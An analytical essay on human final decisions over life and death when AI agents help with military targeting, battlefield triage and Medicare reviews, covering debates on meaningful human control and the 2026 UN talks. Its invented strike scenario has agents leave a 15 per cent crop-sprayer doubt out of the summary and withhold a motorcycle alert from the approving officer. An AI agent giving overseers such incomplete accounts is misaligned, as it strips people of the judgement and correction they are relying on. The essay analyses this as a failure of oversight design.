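# Human final decisions over life and death in blended teams of people and AI agents

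## Human final determination and blended human–agent teams

Human final determination is the requirement that a decision take effect only when an authorised person has made it, whatever an AI system has proposed. Versions of it exist in warfare, emergency medicine and health insurance, where a wrong decision can kill someone. AI systems gather more and more of the evidence for these decisions, draw up the options and carry out what is chosen. Three decisions from 2026 show how differently the requirement can work.

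In June 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network. The software continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds. The department wrote in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the software does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision".

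DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes triage as the quick assessment of patients to find out who needs care soonest, usually by a handful of medics in chaotic and dangerous conditions. In November 2026 the agency held the final of a contest for machines that help with triage. The winners, a University of Maryland team called RoboScout, sent drones and robot dogs to find and examine the casualties. *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (Herschbach, 2026) describes coloured pins on the medics' tablets that direct them to the people in greatest need. The medics still decide whom to treat or evacuate. *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (Infobae, 2026) reports that RoboScout and its medics found every casualty the organisers had placed, while medics without the technology found about half.

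In 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, began a six-year trial called WISeR, in which contractors use AI to review requests for certain services before Medicare covers them. Licensed clinicians are to make the final decisions, according to *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025) from the American College of Physicians, which has concerns about the trial. The head of one contractor, Humata Health, described a stricter rule in Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*, saying that the company's computers can approve requests but never deny them.

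The requirement serves a different purpose in each case. A strike needs the officer's approval, so the default is to do nothing. In the Medicare trial, a person must approve any refusal. Triage has no safe default, because a casualty may die waiting. The medics who worked without machines made no decision about the half they missed. A person can make the final decision only on what reaches her, and in all three settings AI now plays a large part in determining what does.

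### Agents, decision support and the loop

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and tools. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* uses holiday planning to distinguish agents from ordinary chatbots. A chatbot suggests the best time to visit Italy, while an agent books the flights, reserves the hotel and adjusts the itinerary. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that nobody fixes the agent's path at the start. The agent sets intermediate goals, hands off work and replans as results come in, so its user cannot fully know the course of action until the agent has finished it.

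When several agents work on one goal, an orchestrator usually divides the goal into tasks and assigns them to other agents or machines. The orchestrator is software, and is often itself an agent. Lumbra, one of the two contractors that the Department of War names for Agent Network, supplies orchestration technology.

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. In targeting, such systems merge intelligence and nominate and rank targets, but they don't fire weapons. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* explains why they still belong in debates about control over force. They affect the choice itself, whereas a missile that steers itself carries out a choice somebody has already made. The kill chain is the military's name for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The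 department describes Agent Network as decision support, yet the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs it, gives its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Software can evidently be involved in most of the chain while an officer still gives the approval.

The usual terms for the human's role come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which sorted robotic weapons into three kinds. With a human in the loop, the weapon uses force only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input. The terms have since spread to civilian software, where a system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, and one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it.

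These labels describe a person's place in the decision process, but they are a poor guide to what she can do there. Human Rights Watch illustrated this with C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. An operator certifies the target, but has about half a second to overrule the machine. The organisation therefore counted weapons with very thin supervision as fully autonomous, even with a human nominally on the loop. Official definitions differ too. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its own terms with a US directive and noted that the American category "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, so the phrase in a US document does not rule out human supervision.

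### From one tool to a team

A blended team is usually defined as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* adopts this definition from earlier research. It was written by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Team members must depend on each other's work and have some autonomy in carrying out their own parts. The committee therefore doesn't count an infantry soldier's gun, helmet and map as teammates, even though the soldier relies heavily on them. It also doesn't count several people as a team if each reports separately to a superior and gets separate orders back.

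The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling software a teammate. He argues that designers who do so promise something they may not be able to deliver, which misleads users. He prefers the terms "supertools" and "active appliances", which keep it clear whose goals the machine serves. The National Academies committee conceded that AI systems at the time fell well short of good teammates, but it kept the word because it directs attention to the coordination such systems need. The committee also said that teammates need not have equal authority and that people should be in charge, for ethical and practical reasons, so the two sides agree about command. Shneiderman's worry is still serious where lives are at stake, because an officer may take a trusted colleague's silence to mean there is nothing to report, and software may be silent for other reasons.

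The triage contest measured how people and machines depended on each other. In a rehearsal that Tucker (2026) described in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in*, two drones and three robot dogs spent ten minutes locating, photographing and assessing the victims of a staged pile-up before the first medic went in. The scoring rules for the final, set out in DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, gave half the weight to how quickly and accurately the machines located and classified casualties, a fifth to the share of severely injured people whom medics treated in time, and the rest to evacuating casualties in the right order. Teams earned a bonus if their machines ran autonomously for at least 60 per cent of the exercise. Infobae reports that the winning team, RoboScout, steered its machines by hand for almost 40 per cent of each run.

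A person using one tool asks a question, reads the answer and takes the next step herself. The answer may be bad, but she knows what she asked and when. A group of agents changes this in four ways. The agents divide the work among themselves and may ask questions that no person chose. They pass results to each other, so an early mistake can reach the person as a settled fact in a later summary. They decide when a matter needs a human. Once they have an answer, they act on it and fill in whatever it left open.

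Armed forces are now building such teams. Agent Network is meant to replace isolated AI tools with connected agents that take over coordination between systems and staffs, with people supervising, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The US Army's cyber command has mapped out an entire cyber protection team made up of agents. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October 2026 that a human was still in the loop for all of their work, and that his staff ask whether the agent may do each task alone or somebody should check it. The answers change daily and weekly, he said, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). People therefore keep deciding where the boundary between human and agent work lies, based on how the agents have performed so far.

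### One strike proposal, step by step

An invented case, modeled on the US military's main AI targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, makes it easier to see who decides what. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, AI marks a possible target on a screen and analysts validate the mark. The software then ranks the available strike assets. A user compares them by time, distance and fuel and orders the strike, and the system shows the effects. In the invented case, agents have taken over the steps between the mark and the strike order, including the analysts' check.

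A brigade is looking for truck-mounted rocket launchers near a small town. Weeks earlier, its commander, with a legal adviser, set the limits: the area, the permitted kinds of target, the maximum expected civilian harm for any proposal, and the few things agents may do without asking, such as moving a surveillance drone.

At 02:10 the orchestrator decides how to split the night's search among its agents. A video agent marks a long vehicle under netting in a farmyard. Another agent links the spot to a radio call from the evening before. The orchestrator chooses to send a drone for a closer look, which leaves another site unwatched. The agent that estimates how many civilians are nearby chooses thermal images forty minutes old because the newer ones are blurred. A planning agent ranks three ways to strike. The agent that writes the summary chooses to leave out the video agent's estimate of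 a 15 per cent chance that the vehicle is a crop sprayer.

At 02:19 the orchestrator chooses to refer the decision to a person. A major on watch sees the vehicle, the three options with one marked as best, a low estimate of civilian harm, and a note that the vehicle will probably leave within four minutes. She watches the video, asks whether anyone is in the yard, and reads that the agents have detected no one. She approves the top option.

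An execution agent now chooses the aircraft's approach and when to release the weapon. Shortly before release, a motorcycle turns in at the gate. A monitoring agent scores it below the alert threshold, which an engineer set months ago, and so doesn't warn the major, who could still call off the strike. Afterwards, an assessment agent labels the target destroyed, and another agent assembles the record of the night.

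Nobody in this story broke the rule, because the strike took effect only after an authorised person approved it. But approval is only one part of the decision, and each of the other parts could have gone wrong without anyone breaking the rule. The major received evidence and options that had already been prepared, and the crop sprayer was not among them. She had to judge a recommendation, with one question to test it. She had four minutes, and that figure was itself an agent's estimate. The time available varies widely between fields. A C-RAM operator gets half a second, while a WISeR contractor has 72 hours to answer a request, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. It also depends on how many other decisions are waiting. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in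 Iran, and CSIS cites exercises in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The commander made part of the decision weeks in advance by setting limits, and whether those limits were sound did not depend on who was on watch. The major could have stopped the strike at any point until release, but she had no reason to, since nobody told her about the motorcycle. The account given afterwards relies on a record that agents compiled. A contributor to The Cipher Brief wants the Pentagon to require such software to log why it chose one course of action over another. Without that log, an investigator could read the whole file and never learn of the crop sprayer. Illia Pashkov, who founded the company SINT Labs, raised several of these worries in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within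 seconds’* (2026), where he described the danger as a confident agent "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

### Presence, the last word and judgement

People who argue about human control often mean different things by it. Sometimes they mean only that a person is present, as the C-RAM operator is. Sometimes they mean that nothing happens unless a person agrees, which was true of the major. Sometimes they mean that a strike happens because of what a person understood and weighed, and would not have happened if the facts had been against it. This last sense is roughly what writers call meaningful human control, though they disagree about its exact conditions.

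By that standard, the major's case is mixed. She would have refused if the video had shown children in the yard, and to that extent the strike was her doing. But she would probably have approved it even if the vehicle had been a crop sprayer, because nothing on her screen could have shown her the difference. If it really was a launcher and no one else was hurt, she made the right decision, but she was right about the vehicle more because of how the agents sorted the evidence than because of her own judgement. The commander, by contrast, was asleep at 02:19 and did not have the final say on this strike, but his limits had kept whole classes of target off the major's screen.

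The Department of War's announcement of Agent Network contains two of these claims. The first, that commanders remain in charge of every decision, is about who has the last word, and an auditor could check it from the approval logs. The second comes from Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, who spoke of "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", which approval logs cannot establish. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised this problem, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Project Ploughshares raises the same doubt about an operator who approves a targeting decision from a neural network whose reasoning she cannot understand.

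It is unclear whether a person's judgement can still explain who lives and who dies when agents have done most of the work around it. Lou and colleagues give one reason for pessimism. They argue that people and agents can share an understanding of a situation while the people lose real oversight of what follows from it, though this is a theoretical argument rather than an experimental finding. A Pentagon intelligence security official, who is not directly affiliated with Agent Network, also told Defense One that governing all the agents now going into use will be nearly impossible. The triage final gives some reason for optimism, because the machines alerted medics to casualties they would otherwise have missed and so gave them more people to assess.

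## What makes human control meaningful

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. The Ministry of Defence had been less strict two years earlier, when it described in a doctrine note a drone that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval, would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal.

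In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 argued that setting the parameters of a weapon's mission is not enough human control, because somebody does that for every weapon. The group asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and set three requirements. The people planning and launching an attack must know about the target area, why each target was proposed, the aim of the mission and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a deliberate act. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack must answer for the outcome.

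Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, developed the idea of meaningful human control with the political scientist Heather Roff for delegates to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding what is happening, is not in control.

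They then listed what control depends on:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, and it fails gently when it breaks.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome she wants, how the technology works and the place where she will use it.
- A person judges the context and acts while the information is still current, and someone or something can intervene in time.
- People know that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do, and so do the organisations behind them.

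The major who approved the strike on the farmyard would have trouble meeting the conditions on this list. Her summary left out the possible crop sprayer, and the estimate of civilians nearby was based on old images.

Roff and Moyes apply the requirement to each attack separately. Approving a campaign does not give a general control over the strikes within it, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. They base this on the law of armed conflict, which requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions. But they concede that nobody has settled how large an attack can be. If a single "attack" covers every vehicle of one type across a province, the commander may know almost nothing about the places where the weapon will strike.

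The words "over individual attacks" soon dropped out of use. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people had come to read "meaningful human control" as referring to whole weapon systems, certain functions or single attacks. The UN talks now use "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Wood (2026), who studies the ethics of autonomous weapons at Hamburg University of Technology, this is probably because some states found the older phrase too political.

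### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned to the philosophy of free will to explain why these requirements add up to control. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. This means that the process that led to the action must be able to respond to strong reasons for doing something else, and must be the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot go into the street to help someone fails the first test, because he sees the reason to go but cannot act on it. A brainwashed person fails the second, because the reasons he acts on are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both tests to it.

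Their first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. To check this, one asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. For example, if there had been children at the target, would the system have detected them and then behaved as its users had reason to want? Correct results are not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that learned to separate photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

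The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly blame her for those effects. She need not be present when they occur, because responsibility can go back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to make any decision at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he decided to drink.

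Two invented triage systems show that a system can meet one condition without meeting the other. In the first, drones rank casualties for evacuation, and the ranking changes as the medics would want. A man whose breathing worsens moves up the list, and a woman who turns out to have only a broken wrist moves down. The engineers know that the drones misjudge breathing in severe frost, but they assume the medical officer will decide when to use them and do not consider themselves responsible for the results. The medical officer accepts responsibility for the ranking, but nobody has taught her about the frost problem, and she believes the drones work in any weather. The accident happens in June, when there is no frost, and everyone gets care in the right order. The system meets the tracking condition but not the tracing condition, because nobody both understands the drones and accepts responsibility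 for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of weapons and the commanders who use them.

The second system learned from exercises in which the actors playing badly injured people lay down and the others sat or stood, so it ranks people by posture. The medical officer knows this from the test report, and she knows that the families will hold her responsible. But she has two medics for forty casualties, and she decides to use the drones. The system puts a man with internal bleeding at the bottom of the list because he is sitting against a wall. Tracing succeeds because the outcome leads back to an officer who understood the system and her own role, but tracking fails. The man would have had the same place on the list however badly he was bleeding.

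The first system performed better that night, but it is still dangerous because nobody will know to switch it off in a hard winter. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing means that someone can be blamed afterwards and also that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm.

A decision can meet both conditions and still be wrong. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, for military advantage, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the weapon to be under meaningful human control. It responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she is clearly culpable.

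Wood thinks that tracking is too strict a requirement. He imagines a smart thermostat that keeps an office at the temperature its owner finds comfortable. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, although a visiting colleague has a medical condition and may fall ill in the cold. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, but Wood still considers it under the owner's control and says the owner failed to think of his colleague. By the same reasoning, the officer with the posture-based drones was in control and made a bad choice. That reasoning may be enough for deciding whom to blame, but it is of little use to the man against the wall, whose survival depended on whether anything in the system would respond to his bleeding.

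### Four properties for designers

An engineer cannot build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2021) turns the two conditions into four properties that a design team can work on.

First, the system should have an explicit boundary around the morally serious situations in which it may operate. Carmakers already define the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to also specify what the system ought to do, because a system can do things it ought not to, just as a hammer can hit a person as well as a nail. Second, people and AI agents should have compatible representations of the system and its surroundings. Third, a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. Fourth, what the AI agents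 do should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

In the launcher case, the commander's limits on area, target type and civilian harm partly satisfy the first property. The second was not met, because the video agent's doubt about the vehicle never reached the major. She was then responsible for the strike with four minutes to decide, which is hard to reconcile with the third. The fourth is in doubt because the engineer who set the alert threshold may never have thought he was deciding whether an officer would hear about a motorcycle.

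Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues identified these properties by brainstorming across engineering, philosophy and design, and illustrated them with scenarios about automated cars and AI-based hiring. A design team can use the properties to decide where to look for problems, but how much of each is enough remains a matter of judgement.

### What the human is for

In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Davidovic (2023) argues that people usually debate who should have control, and when, without first asking why they want it. She distinguishes five purposes, which call for a human at different points.

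If the purpose of human control is safety, the person should have whichever role tests show prevents the most harm. That might be making the final decision, but it might also be monitoring the system or deciding whether to deploy it. She may only need an explanation of when not to trust the system.

If the purpose of human control is responsibility, there is more freedom in where to place the human. Even an arbitrary assignment can work if it is clear. But the person should know enough to have a justified belief about what the system will do. Davidovic distinguishes responsibility from accountability in the narrow sense of knowing why a system chose one option over another. Software can sometimes provide that explanation, but it cannot take responsibility.

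Protecting human dignity is more restrictive. Davidovic writes that, on most accounts of dignity, a person must be the last link in the kill chain and in a real sense the immediate cause of the death.

Human control can also serve consent and democratic participation, in which case some of it should lie with the people the decision affects. Davidovic's example is parole, where prisoners should understand a risk score well enough to challenge it. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment has a similar interest.

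The last purpose is to keep institutions stable, and the appearance of control may be enough for that. A backup driver might make pedestrians trust an automated car even if she does nothing for its safety. Davidovic leaves open whether this is a good reason to have her there. It seems a risky reason where lives are at stake, because the public cannot easily tell whether a person is there to catch errors or to reassure them.

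These differences affect where in the process an army places the major. An army concerned mainly with safety might move her to the start, when the video agent first marked the vehicle and there was still time to consider whether it was a crop sprayer. An army concerned with the dignity of the people in the farmyard would have to keep her at the end. An army concerned with both may need two people, one at each point.

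### The argument from dignity

Dignity is the strongest reason to leave the final decision to a human, because the argument does not depend on how well machines perform. The Holy See has defended the view at the UN that letting a machine control whether a human being lives or dies is wrong in itself. Davidovic notes that the same concern could apply to end-of-life decisions and the distribution of medical resources.

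Article 36 also argues from the nature of law that the rule against excessive civilian harm sets no fixed threshold, so someone has to make a moral judgement each time. It adds that choosing to follow the rule has value only if one is free to break it, and no one would want to deploy a weapon with that freedom.

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that people must take part in decisions to kill so that one side in a war recognises the humanity of the other. DiNapoli imagines an autonomous Reaper drone following a group of enemy fighters through a city. The drone waits until they turn into a quieter street, then fires, killing them and several civilians. The strike is lawful, but a human might have waited one more block, when the fighters would have reached a clearing with no civilians in it.

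The example supports his conclusion less well than it first appears to, because a programmer could tell the drone to wait for the clearing, and a frightened or vengeful human might not wait. If dignity requires a human to decide, it must be because of what the decision expresses, regardless of its results. But then dignity also requires more than a human making the final decision. An officer who approves dozens of targets, spending a few seconds on each, makes the final decision in every killing but hardly recognises the targets as people.

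### Too vague, or too strict

A common complaint is that meaningful human control can mean almost anything. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of how writers use the idea, counted 103 passages that were neutral on whether it is a suitable guiding principle, 59 in favour and 6 critical. Some of the scepticism came from the term's vagueness.

Roff and Moyes reply that the word "meaningful" only indicates that people still have to agree on what kind of control is necessary. They see more danger in relying on existing law alone, because people could also stretch the meaning of its key terms, such as "attack". DiNapoli compares the phrase "meaningful human control" to the "reasonable person" in the law of negligence and to the duty in war to take "all feasible precautions". Lawyers work with both, and practice has gradually made them clearer.

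Courts worked out what "reasonable" means by deciding cases in public, but much of the practice that would define human control in war is secret. The campaign group Article 36 complained in 2013 that Britain published neither its legal reviews of new weapons nor its rules of engagement. A vague standard is unlikely to become clearer if nobody outside the armed forces can see how they apply it.

Wood has the opposite worry. He argues that some readings of the requirement make it a "ban in disguise", because they demand that a person supervise or approve the system while it operates, which no fully autonomous system could satisfy. He proposes instead that people establish control beforehand, by limiting where and when they deploy a system and what it may target. He assumes that they act in good faith.

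Article 36 openly called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons in the same paper that introduced the phrase, so the charge of disguise does not fit it. Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to make the timely intervention, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, so they do not demand constant supervision. They do exclude a weapon that begins a new attack without a human order, so their disagreement with Wood depends largely on how much one order may cover.

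Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can keep control without being close to the event in time or space. But they doubt that following today's targeting procedures is enough to ensure control, because requiring a commander to assess a weapon does not make her able to do so. A general deploying an autonomous weapon would have to assess, among other things, whether it can obey the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

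### When the last word makes things worse

A more practical objection is that requiring human approval can lead to deaths. People tire and make mistakes, and a medic who stops to confirm a correct ranking delays treatment. On this view, if a system does better alone than with a person, reliability should count for more than the person's presence. One critical passage in the health review argues that medical emergencies may justify giving up meaningful human control so that robots can act unconditionally for the patient's benefit. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) even discusses the reverse arrangement, in which AI controls humans.

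A contributor to the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that the usual requirements for human control may be impossible to meet in a meaningful way, given the limits of human thinking, how algorithms produce their results and how fast they act.

DiNapoli answers that control does not require a person to repeat the machine's work, just as a conductor does not have to play every instrument. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a conductor can hear a wrong note, while the major had no way to learn about the crop sprayer.

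Davidovic's distinctions offer a better answer. Where safety is the only purpose, the objection is correct, and a person should have a role only where there is evidence that she improves it. Nobody's dignity suffers when a C-RAM gun shoots down a mortar shell, so there is little reason to slow the gun down for an operator's approval. Roff and Moyes could accept most of this, since they make reliability a part of control and deny that someone who merely presses a button has any control.

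The decision is hardest to assign when a machine would make fewer fatal errors but dignity still seems to require a person. Anyone who insists on a human decision in these cases has to accept that more people may die as a result, and should say how many additional deaths would be too many. This position is especially hard to defend in triage, because any additional deaths would be among the patients the rule is supposed to protect.

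### DiNapoli's case against the loop

DiNapoli wants the US military to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting and to stop asking whether a human is in or on the loop. The United States has consistently rejected a human control standard in international talks, although he thinks its practice already resembles one. His first reason for dropping the loop is that nobody can say where it is. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for keeping a safe distance. The same problem affects the US Air Force's planned robotic wingmen, for which a human pilot is supposed to call the plays, as in American football. Agents that take on many tasks will make the boundary even harder to draw.

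Requiring a human in the loop also sets no minimum for what that person does. DiNapoli borrows a list of nine roles from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. The roles range from correcting errors to being a "warm body" whose presence preserves a job, and a person in any of them would count as a human in the loop.

His third reason is that the loop metaphor draws attention away from designers. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The US Navy first blamed the crew and later charged the captain with homicide. Accident investigators then found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Finally, DiNapoli objects that the metaphor puts the machine at the centre and places people in relation to it.

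DiNapoli proposes replacing the loop with a simple test, under which human control is generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. A soldier can fire a mortar without knowing Newtonian physics, but somebody must understand how the weapon works. DiNapoli gives the example of an analyst who asks an AI platform for ten priority targets. However carefully she words her request, her control is an illusion if even the developers do not understand how the platform produces its list.

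According to DiNapoli, people can control a system by designing and testing it, by operating it as an integral part of the system, or by overseeing it. Less involvement in one requires more in the others. He compares this to a father who lets his own well-taught child walk ahead in the park but stays within reach of the neighbour's child. On this view, even a C-RAM gun in fully automatic mode can be under meaningful human control, because the engineers who programmed it built their judgement into it.

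This trade-off is the most contestable part of his proposal. DiNapoli acknowledges that the ICRC is unsure whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when the weapon selects and attacks its target. If months of testing had shown that the agents in the launcher case almost never mistake farm machinery for launchers, DiNapoli could regard the strike as under human control, even though the major saw so little. Roff and Moyes could not, because they ask for a judgement about the specific farmyard on that night, and the engineers did not know the farmyard existed.

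## What the rules on weapons require

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires some judgement about the specific place being attacked, although it has no article on AI and never uses the phrase "human control". It places duties on states and people. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, adds that the law places no duties on machines.

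Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out the most detailed duties. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must call off the attack. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but customary law binds them to the core of these duties.

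The duties attach to the attack, so they apply whether a person or an AI found the target. They cover AI that selects and ranks targets for a person to approve, which many newer texts do not cover. The major had to verify the vehicle under the netting even though agents had proposed it as a target. The law does not settle how far she could rely on the agents for that checking. What is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, and a tribunal might accept that, with four minutes left, she could only read a summary and watch a video. It might also ask why nobody had built the system to show her the uncertainties it had recorded.

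States disagree about whether the law requires a person to reach these conclusions. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the experts' last session, records Israel's view that humanitarian law contains no requirement of "human determination". Israel wanted the text to specify the legal result and let states choose how to achieve it. The ICRC told the same meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC said this is not a new rule, because users of any weapon must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what it does.

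### From "context-appropriate" to "control and human judgement"

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 the members asked the expert group to draw up elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, without saying whether it would be binding. The group met for thirty days over three years.

Its draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. "Context-appropriate" let the required amount of control vary between, for example, a gun defending a ship and a drone over a town. Under the measures the draft listed, a human in a responsible chain of command had to assess the legal obligations. Those using the weapon had to be able to anticipate and control its effects, partly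 by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it could undertake alone. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and people had to be able to deactivate it in time, unless it could destroy or disable itself.

These measures concern several moments, most of them before the attack. Nothing in the list says that a person must approve each target.

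In the final week the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel had objected that the original phrase, read as a single concept, suggests continuing human control while the weapon operates. Britain also liked the new order, because armed forces use many kinds of control, some over people and some over equipment, and what matters is that human judgement directs them. Pakistan preferred the old order. It argued that if only the judgement is called human, someone could read "control" as a machine's control over itself. Norway considered even the old phrase a major concession, but would accept the new order if the rest of the text kept the substance of human control.

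The next sentence mattered more than the word order. Under the chair's proposal, people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that the use of the weapon will comply with humanitarian law. Israel wanted to remove the requirement that people make this determination and require only that the use comply. Norway, building on a proposal from Ireland, wanted people to make the necessary legal judgements and remain able to act on them, including when changing circumstances require them to reassess.

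If the vehicle was a launcher and the strike was lawful, the strike would satisfy Israel's sentence whatever the major understood. It would satisfy the chair's sentence at 02:19 if she had concluded from the estimated effects that it was legal. The motorcycle at the gate matters under Norway's sentence, because somebody has to be able to reconsider when a civilian arrives. Pakistan pointed out that a state could meet the chair's requirement by making its determination in good faith beforehand, "whatever capacity it did or did not have" to restrain the weapon afterwards. It distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act.

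Singapore objected that the ability to intervene throughout the operation contradicts autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that its wording does not demand constant direct control, but that if the law requires a judgement at some point, a person must be able to apply the result at that point. This answer works for the farmyard, where there was time to wait for the motorcycle to leave. It works less well for Singapore's air defence system, where a judgement that takes longer than the threat's approach can only be made in advance.

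The chair's text that week also dropped the separate mention of the number of engagements, on the ground that "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC were among those who asked for it to be restored. Of these proposals, a cap on the number of engagements before someone must reauthorise the weapon came closest to the control over individual attacks that Article 36 had asked for in 2013.

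### The report of 4 September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, though the session ended in the early hours of the next day, after the chair had suggested stopping the clock to gain time. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report is not binding (The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*).

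In den Bosch presented the report to member states the following week. According to the meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. It also contains prohibitions, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life and provisions on accountability. Italy confirmed that the control may be direct or indirect.

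Consensus required major concessions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Austria said that a few delegations had brought in changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

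One revision affects what an officer must know about her weapon. The December draft called for states to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects. On 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised text called only for ensuring that these things can be understood. A weapon that its engineers understand might meet the later wording even if the officer who uses it does not understand it, as with the medical officer who had never heard about drones and frost.

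Shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. It also said they should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, a weapon may act on its own within mission parameters that a person has authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. Türkiye added that "must" in the report only restates duties that each state already has, and that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

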